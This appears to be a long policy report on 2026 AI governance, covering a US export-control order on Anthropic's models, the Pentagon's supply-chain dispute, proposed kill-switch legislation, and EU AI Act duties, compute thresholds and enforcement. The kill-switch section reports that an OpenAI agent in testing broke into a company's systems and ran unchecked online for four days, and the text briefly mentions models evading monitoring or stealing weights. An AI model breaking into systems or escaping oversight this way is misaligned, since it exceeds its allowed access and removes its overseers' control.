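BIS's record supports the essay. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June and that companies widely rely on them. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act,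 a bill that would give BIS power over remote access by foreigners. Critics of the Anthropic order cite the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have that power. This evidence is fairly weak, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The government could reply that using a model can amount to taking it. In "distillation", a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write software as readable source code and ship it as object code, which only a computer can easily use. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from the object code to something like the source, but the deemed-export rule in the same regulations still excludes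 object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make an AI conversation a release. Distillation may be much more practical than reverse engineering, but the comparison shows that the regulations don't treat everything a foreigner could reconstruct as already released.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that a model's answer might itself be "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer might meet that definition if, for example, it contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. Giving that answer to a user would count as a release. But this argument supports controls only on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Rozenshtein writes, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be relied on to block those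 answers. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

The government's legal case is strongest for the model's weights. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay agree that giving a foreign person direct access to them is probably a release of technology. Ordinary customers never have that access, but some of Anthropic's foreign employees do. The order was therefore easiest to defend legally when it barred some of the researchers who could have helped fix the problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June, before he granted ordinary foreign customers any relief.

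Other laws don't clearly fill the gap. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute that authorizes such sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a holding category for newly sensitive technology, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. That would make the rule much clearer, but BIS would still have to explain how a foreigner's use of a hosted service counts as an export.

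Under the existing regulations, the critics have the stronger argument about hosted use. A judge might still defer to the government on national security, but none has yet had to decide the question.

Legion's lawsuit could have settled whether the order was lawful. The company builds legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also invoked the exemption for informational materials. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on the merits, and the Commerce Department can use the same legal theory again. Anthropic negotiated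 instead of suing. An order that lasts 18 days is hard to challenge because the dispute can end before a judge rules on its legality.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI is not publicly known to have received a comparable order. HSF Kramer cites reports from late June that the administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with approved organisations, while officials looked into security concerns. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released the model to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Axios reported that the company had described the government's reviews as unsustainable. OpenAI released the model broadly in July.

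As far as is publicly known, OpenAI could legally have refused. But its main competitor's best models had been offline for two weeks when the preview began, and OpenAI might have received a similar letter if it had refused. The preview also began before officials had written the framework for early access, so OpenAI had no established procedure to follow and its customers could not know how long they would have to wait.

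### The request to pause cryptography research

By the end of the year, the government was reportedly using the informal route for research as well as releases. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and confine any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story and dates the request to some weeks earlier.

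The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They argued that the research gave defenders time to act, and they announced no pause. However, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that they have restricted access to the work.

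*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked for a pause and that it is unclear whether every company complied. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming them, and compares the practice to "a secret regulatory regime". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI.

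If the reports are right, the request goes well beyond the June order, which covers early access to finished models for officials and trusted partners. Officials would be influencing what a company investigates with models that only its own staff can use. The case for this is clear, because a method for breaking widely used encryption would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service that stole it. But a pause in two American companies protects the public only until another laboratory finds the same weaknesses. The joint statement makes this point when it calls for everyone to move quickly to the new standards.

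### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Commerce Department thought too many people could use Anthropic's models. In an older dispute, the Pentagon objected that Anthropic wouldn't let the military use them freely enough.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal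 within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March, because officials had acted under two different laws. The rulings have gone in opposite directions:

- **Northern California.** A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government on 27 March. In August the court held the designation before it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as HSF Kramer reports in a November note, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.
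- **Washington, D.C.** The federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk.

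The two courts were applying different laws, so in theory one designation could be upheld and the other struck down. In practice, the rulings conflict over how far judges should accept the government's stated reasons. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also complained that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required.

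CCIA, a technology industry association, shares some of these concerns. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

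The public can still use Claude despite the designation, but it shows other developers what can happen to a company that refuses a government demand. It also made the June export order look suspicious. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that it proved the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein and Just Security both note the suspicion that officials had singled the company out. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But Amazon supplied the report that alarmed officials, the Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, and OpenAI also had to limit its launch.

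### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House denies that it licenses AI models, and the disclaimer in the June order formally supports that denial. Developers also still release models without asking for permission. Anthropic decided on its own to launch Fable 5, and the government intervened only afterwards, in response to a specific report.

Critics answer that a developer with a frontier model now needs the government's consent in practice. This was true for two models between 12 and 30 June, because Lutnick's letter required a licence, set out how to apply for one and threatened penalties for not having one. It is harder to say whether anything similar applies to other models at other times.

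Kessler's testimony in July is the best evidence that the threat of export controls puts pressure on developers to join the voluntary scheme. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers who stray from the route in the June order now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. Kessler has the power to impose export controls, and he was telling developers what might happen if they declined to take part. HSF Kramer similarly advises companies that the scheme may be voluntary on its face, but the threat of sudden controls makes it risky to stay out.

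VandeHei's report of rejected models would considerably strengthen the critics' case if anyone could name the models or say what happened to them. Outsiders also cannot tell how often the Commerce Department has used its power, because "is informed" letters are private. The public knows about the June letter mainly because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

The denial is accurate about Executive Order 14409 but misleading about the government's conduct. Since June, "de facto licensing" has been a fair description for the few strongest American models, but not for the rest of the industry. Even for those models, the term makes the arrangement sound somewhat more orderly than it is. In an ordinary licensing system, applicants know what they must show, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. Anthropic had none of this information in June, and Spencer Fane notes that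 the letter ending the controls also set no criteria for reimposing them.

### Bills that would create legal powers

Anthropic itself has asked for a law. Days before the June letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, and that there should be protection against political favouritism. The company repeated the request on the night it switched off its models. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

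Two bills would give the government powers that it lacks or has had to improvise. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which would settle much of the argument about hosted models. The Commerce Department would still need to establish that a particular model is controlled technology, and the bill wouldn't create a review before release. The House has passed the bill, and Mayer Brown described it as pending at the end of June.

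The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different danger. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July after an OpenAI agent in testing broke into a technology company's systems, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would let CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, order frontier developers to build in a means of slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, supports the bill by pointing out that the OpenAI models had operated unchecked on the internet for four days. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that the problem is not so simple to fix. The bill would at least publicly name an agency and a power, which the June letter did not. But Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, so a missing off switch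 was not the problem in that case.

Neither bill is known to have become law by early December, nor are any of the broader proposals for compulsory testing. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November and will then take control. Their senior member on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Gregory Meeks, has complained that the administration makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his agreement, so the new majority may learn the Commerce Department's reasons for the June order well before it can pass a law.

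## European Union: which models are covered and what their developers must do

The European Union regulates AI through a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation 2024/1689. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass it into domestic law. The EU based it on two articles of its treaties: Article 114, which lets the EU set common rules so that the single market works, and Article 16, which concerns personal data.

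The Act regulates the EU market, so it applies to anyone who places a model on that market, wherever they are based. A developer in California or Hangzhou whose model Europeans can buy or download has the same duties as Mistral in Paris. A developer outside the EU must usually also appoint a representative in the EU before placing its model on the market.

### Where general-purpose models fit

The Act mostly regulates AI systems according to how they are used. It bans some practices, and an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), extended the ban to systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, are subject to detailed requirements, most of which the EU has postponed. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and synthetic media generators, and most other uses carry no special obligations.

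General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, since the same model may write poems in one product and screen job applicants in another. In the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha notes that the first draft didn't cover these models and links their addition to the rapid spread of generative AI. Lawmakers gave them their own chapter, which sets basic duties for every provider and further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The July amendments didn't change the articles on classification and basic duties.

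The statute defines a general-purpose model vaguely, as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a test that is easier to check. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. A model above the 10²³ threshold is still excluded if its abilities are too narrow. For example, one trained with 10²⁴ operations falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech or play chess.

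The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them risks enforcement action that it would have to overturn in court.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing on the market includes offering a model for download, through a cloud service or inside an application. It also includes internal uses that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a company's unreleased model writes most of the code for its public products, the Commission could argue that this use is essential to them. The company could reply that the Act's definition excludes models used for research,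 development or prototyping before they reach the market. It isn't clear from the text who would be right.

A business that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes a provider. Under the Commission's test, it becomes one if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even then, it generally has to document only its changes and the new training data.

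### Estimating the training compute

A provider then needs to find out whether its model belongs to the upper level. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, citing the research group Epoch AI, and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

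Developers can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is:

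6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, but it is well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. To stay under the EU threshold, the developer would have to stop training after about 4.2 trillion tokens, 28% of the planned run.

"Cumulative" means that the total includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. If the developer in the example used another 4 × 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, the total would rise to 4 × 10²⁵.

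"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb should count only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion of them per token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, less than half the threshold.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, according to the Act's recitals. In the worked example, the two weeks would probably start when the developer settled on the training plan, not when the run passed 4.2 trillion tokens.

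The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before its release, in time to discuss safeguards with the developer. It gets the notice and the supporting calculation, but not the early access to the model that American officials get.

A provider that thinks its model doesn't belong in this class can include its arguments with the notification. It must show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed theirs. A company that used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations with outdated methods might have a model far behind the frontier, and it could submit test results to show this.

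A provider that contests its model's classification bears the burden of proof, and contesting doesn't suspend the duties. They end when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a sensible provider will keep complying while it waits.

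### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted out of text and data mining. Finally, they must publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

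Article 55 of the EU's AI Act adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

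| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model under a free, open-source licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
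| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Open-source providers get the exemptions only if they don't charge for the model and they publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so the most capable open models are subject to the full set of duties, including those that apply before publication. The American framework, by contrast, reportedly leaves open models out of its early review.

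These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice and its safety chapter

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify which risks or how much mitigation is enough. Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers whose models carry systemic risk.

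A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for other risks specific to its model. The code is therefore much broader than the American order, which requires tests of cyber capability alone.

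For each risk, the company sets its own tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might cover models that help an amateur exploit known flaws, and a higher one models that find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems by themselves. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then describes the safeguards it will need at each tier and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it isn't, the company must hold back or restrict the model until it is.

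If developers set their own tiers, a company under commercial pressure can make them too lenient, and two companies may reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models. The argument for this approach is that nobody knows enough yet to write good tiers into law. Tests that were hard for models in 2024 can be trivial two years later, and developers can revise a framework much faster than the EU can amend a statute. The AI Office also sees the developers' reasoning and can challenge it. On balance, the arrangement seems reasonable for a young field, but it depends on the AI Office having staff who can tell when a company has chosen tiers to suit itself.

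Evaluations must bring out the model's full abilities, since a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators after a proper search. Companies must protect unreleased weights from outside attackers and insiders until they delete or publish the weights.

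The company puts the results in a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model reaches the market. The report describes the model, the evaluations, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. The AI Office may therefore have only an interim account of a model's risks when Europeans start using it.

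The code also sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. New York allows 72 hours, so the European deadline is shorter for infrastructure disruptions and much longer for serious harm to health. The Commission has since published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

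### Who signed and what signing changes

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers had signed by then. Shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the European Commission wrote that most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were implementing it.

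Meta, which hasn't signed the code, has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as Google, which has. Signing changes how a company proves that it has met them. A signatory can point to the code, and the Commission mainly checks whether the company keeps to it. A company that hasn't signed must persuade the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information.

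Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and offered to work with them so that their models could launch in Europe without delay. Following the code doesn't fully protect a provider legally, because under the Act only compliance with a European harmonised standard creates a presumption that the provider meets its duties. The code is meant to serve until such a standard exists.

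Kaplan had a point about the code's reach, since Article 55 doesn't mention the code's provisions on independent evaluators, a framework within four weeks or a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. But refusing to sign probably spares a company less work than it seems to. Commission officials judging whether another method is adequate will naturally compare it with the code, and the company will then have to justify every difference.

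### How well the threshold finds dangerous models

The case for counting computation is practical. The European Commission explains that the number combines a model's size and the amount of training data, and that providers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before the model exists, when its abilities cannot yet be tested. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability.

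*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted this weakness before the Act took effect. It said that some models trained with little computation could pose significant risks, and that better algorithms were steadily reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, the model in the worked example would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two. By the second year, an equally dangerous model would fall below the threshold.

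In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, yet DeepSeek's own tests put the model close to the leading closed models of the time.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories should slow down at agreed limits. Those limits would be based partly on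 pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes the later training stages, citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Including them makes the figure comparable with the EU's cumulative count. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

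Anthropic's disclosure counts against California's threshold, which evidently misses models at or near the frontier. It is much weaker evidence against the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A Claude model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the European definition but not the Californian one. Anthropic has not said whether any of its leading models used fewer than 10²⁵.

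McCandlish's other remarks suggest that the European threshold still covers some of Anthropic's models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most rivals because Anthropic trains more efficiently. If he is right, at least some Claude models fall between the two thresholds. But he also argued that regulators should consider more than the size of a single training run, including what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

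In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital attributes these gains to reinforcement learning. The comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test set-ups. Still, they suggest that a computing operation spent on reinforcement learning can add more capability than one spent on pretraining, although the EU's compute total counts both equally.

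A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10²⁵ FLOP with models well behind the frontier, and each will have to notify the Commission and either comply or argue that the obligations should not apply to its model. Officials could spend their time on mediocre models while a more efficient and more capable one stays below the threshold.

One of the Act's two remedies is to change the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, when improvements in algorithms or hardware make it out of date. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is quicker than new legislation, though the European Parliament and the member states can block it. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10²⁵.

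The Commission can also designate a particular model as posing systemic risk, whatever computation its training took. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under *Annex XIII* of the AI Act, it must consider the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A recital also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model with modest abilities could therefore qualify because half of Europe's businesses rely on it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this criterion of reach. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

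Designation would be a good way to cover the next DeepSeek, but it is slower than the automatic rule. A provider whose model is below 10²⁵ FLOP will normally see no reason to notify the Commission, which may therefore learn what the model can do only when the public does. If the weights are open, that is too late for any duty meant to apply before release. Read literally, Article 51 covers a model below the threshold if suitable tests show high-impact capabilities, even without a designation. But the Commission's guidance describes this route as the "compute threshold condition", and a provider could hardly know which test results would count until the Commission names the benchmarks.

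The most useful improvement would be to name the criteria for judging models. Kaplan proposes judging them by a combination of their final abilities, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves. The Commission could keep computation as the early warning and add published tests of this kind for models that need less computation. The Act already gives it the power to do so.

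### What the Act leaves out

The Act's exclusion for national security and defence covers only AI that companies supply or governments use exclusively for those purposes. The Act still applies to a general-purpose model if an army is just one of its users, and a provider that sells the same model to a defence ministry and to the public must still meet its obligations for the public version. The Act does not cover a special version that only an intelligence service receives.

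Each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Office can ask how a provider limits the risk of cyberattacks, but it has no procedure for giving European defenders a head start. If a developer offers a model like Mythos only to selected partners, the Act doesn't require the developer to include any European ones.

The Act does not generally require officials to approve a model with systemic risk before its release, and notifying the Commission doesn't start a waiting period. Once the provider has met its duties, it can launch the model even if the AI Office hasn't finished reading the report. Under the code, the provider also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to use its enforcement powers, and by then the model may already be in use across Europe.

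## European Union: how the AI Office investigates and penalises

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to make developers of general-purpose models answer questions, open their models to testing and pay fines. The developers' duties had already applied for a year, but until then the AI Office could only deal with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Over the next four months the Office used its mildest power, the request for information. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

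### Who supervises what

The Commission alone enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models, acting through the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), three bodies share enforcement of the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those that EU institutions use.

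For example, the AI Office would take the case if OpenAI's own chatbot failed to tell people they were talking to a machine, but a national authority would handle the same fault in an insurer's chatbot that ran on the same model. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a separate way to supervise that product.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and the national authorities. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Office then decides whether to use its powers.

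The Office has also opened three online channels: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for people who work with providers. The confidential channel may be the most useful for frontier models, since outsiders rarely see a developer's internal tests.

### From a question to a fine

An investigation normally starts with a request under Article 91, which lets the Commission ask a provider for documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A false, incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern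 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses, or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. That would bring the Office closer to American practice, but a provider could object that the Act exempts research before release.

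Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. It can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, but EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal without strong evidence. Withdrawal would also do little about open weights that Europeans had already downloaded. A provider can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

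Fines come under Article 101. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before deciding. The ceiling is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) sets out. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the calculation is:

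0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The two limits, €15 million and 3% of annual turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies and can be a heavier burden. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15% of a year's sales. The percentage is applied to turnover in the preceding financial year, which helps companies that are growing quickly. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion to €40 billion in a year, the ceiling during the second year would be €300 million. These are maximums, and the Commission must take account of how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the company has promised under the code of practice.

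The company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission's decision stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it at the company's request. A provider facing a fine in Europe still gets written findings and a hearing first, which Anthropic did not get before the US Commerce Department's June letter took effect.

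### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but he found them more demanding than the title suggests. The Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were covered, prepared their documents, appointed a European representative, and signed the code or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

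Two days later Euractiv published an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It had also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

A separate set of questions, on copyright, went to more than 30 developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

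Virkkunen didn't name any recipients. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but said others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had heard from the Commission. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, writes that the August requests went mainly to companies that weren't yet in informal talks with the Office. Focusing on those companies was a sensible use of a new power, but it may have left the companies with the most publicised safety failures under less formal pressure than smaller ones.

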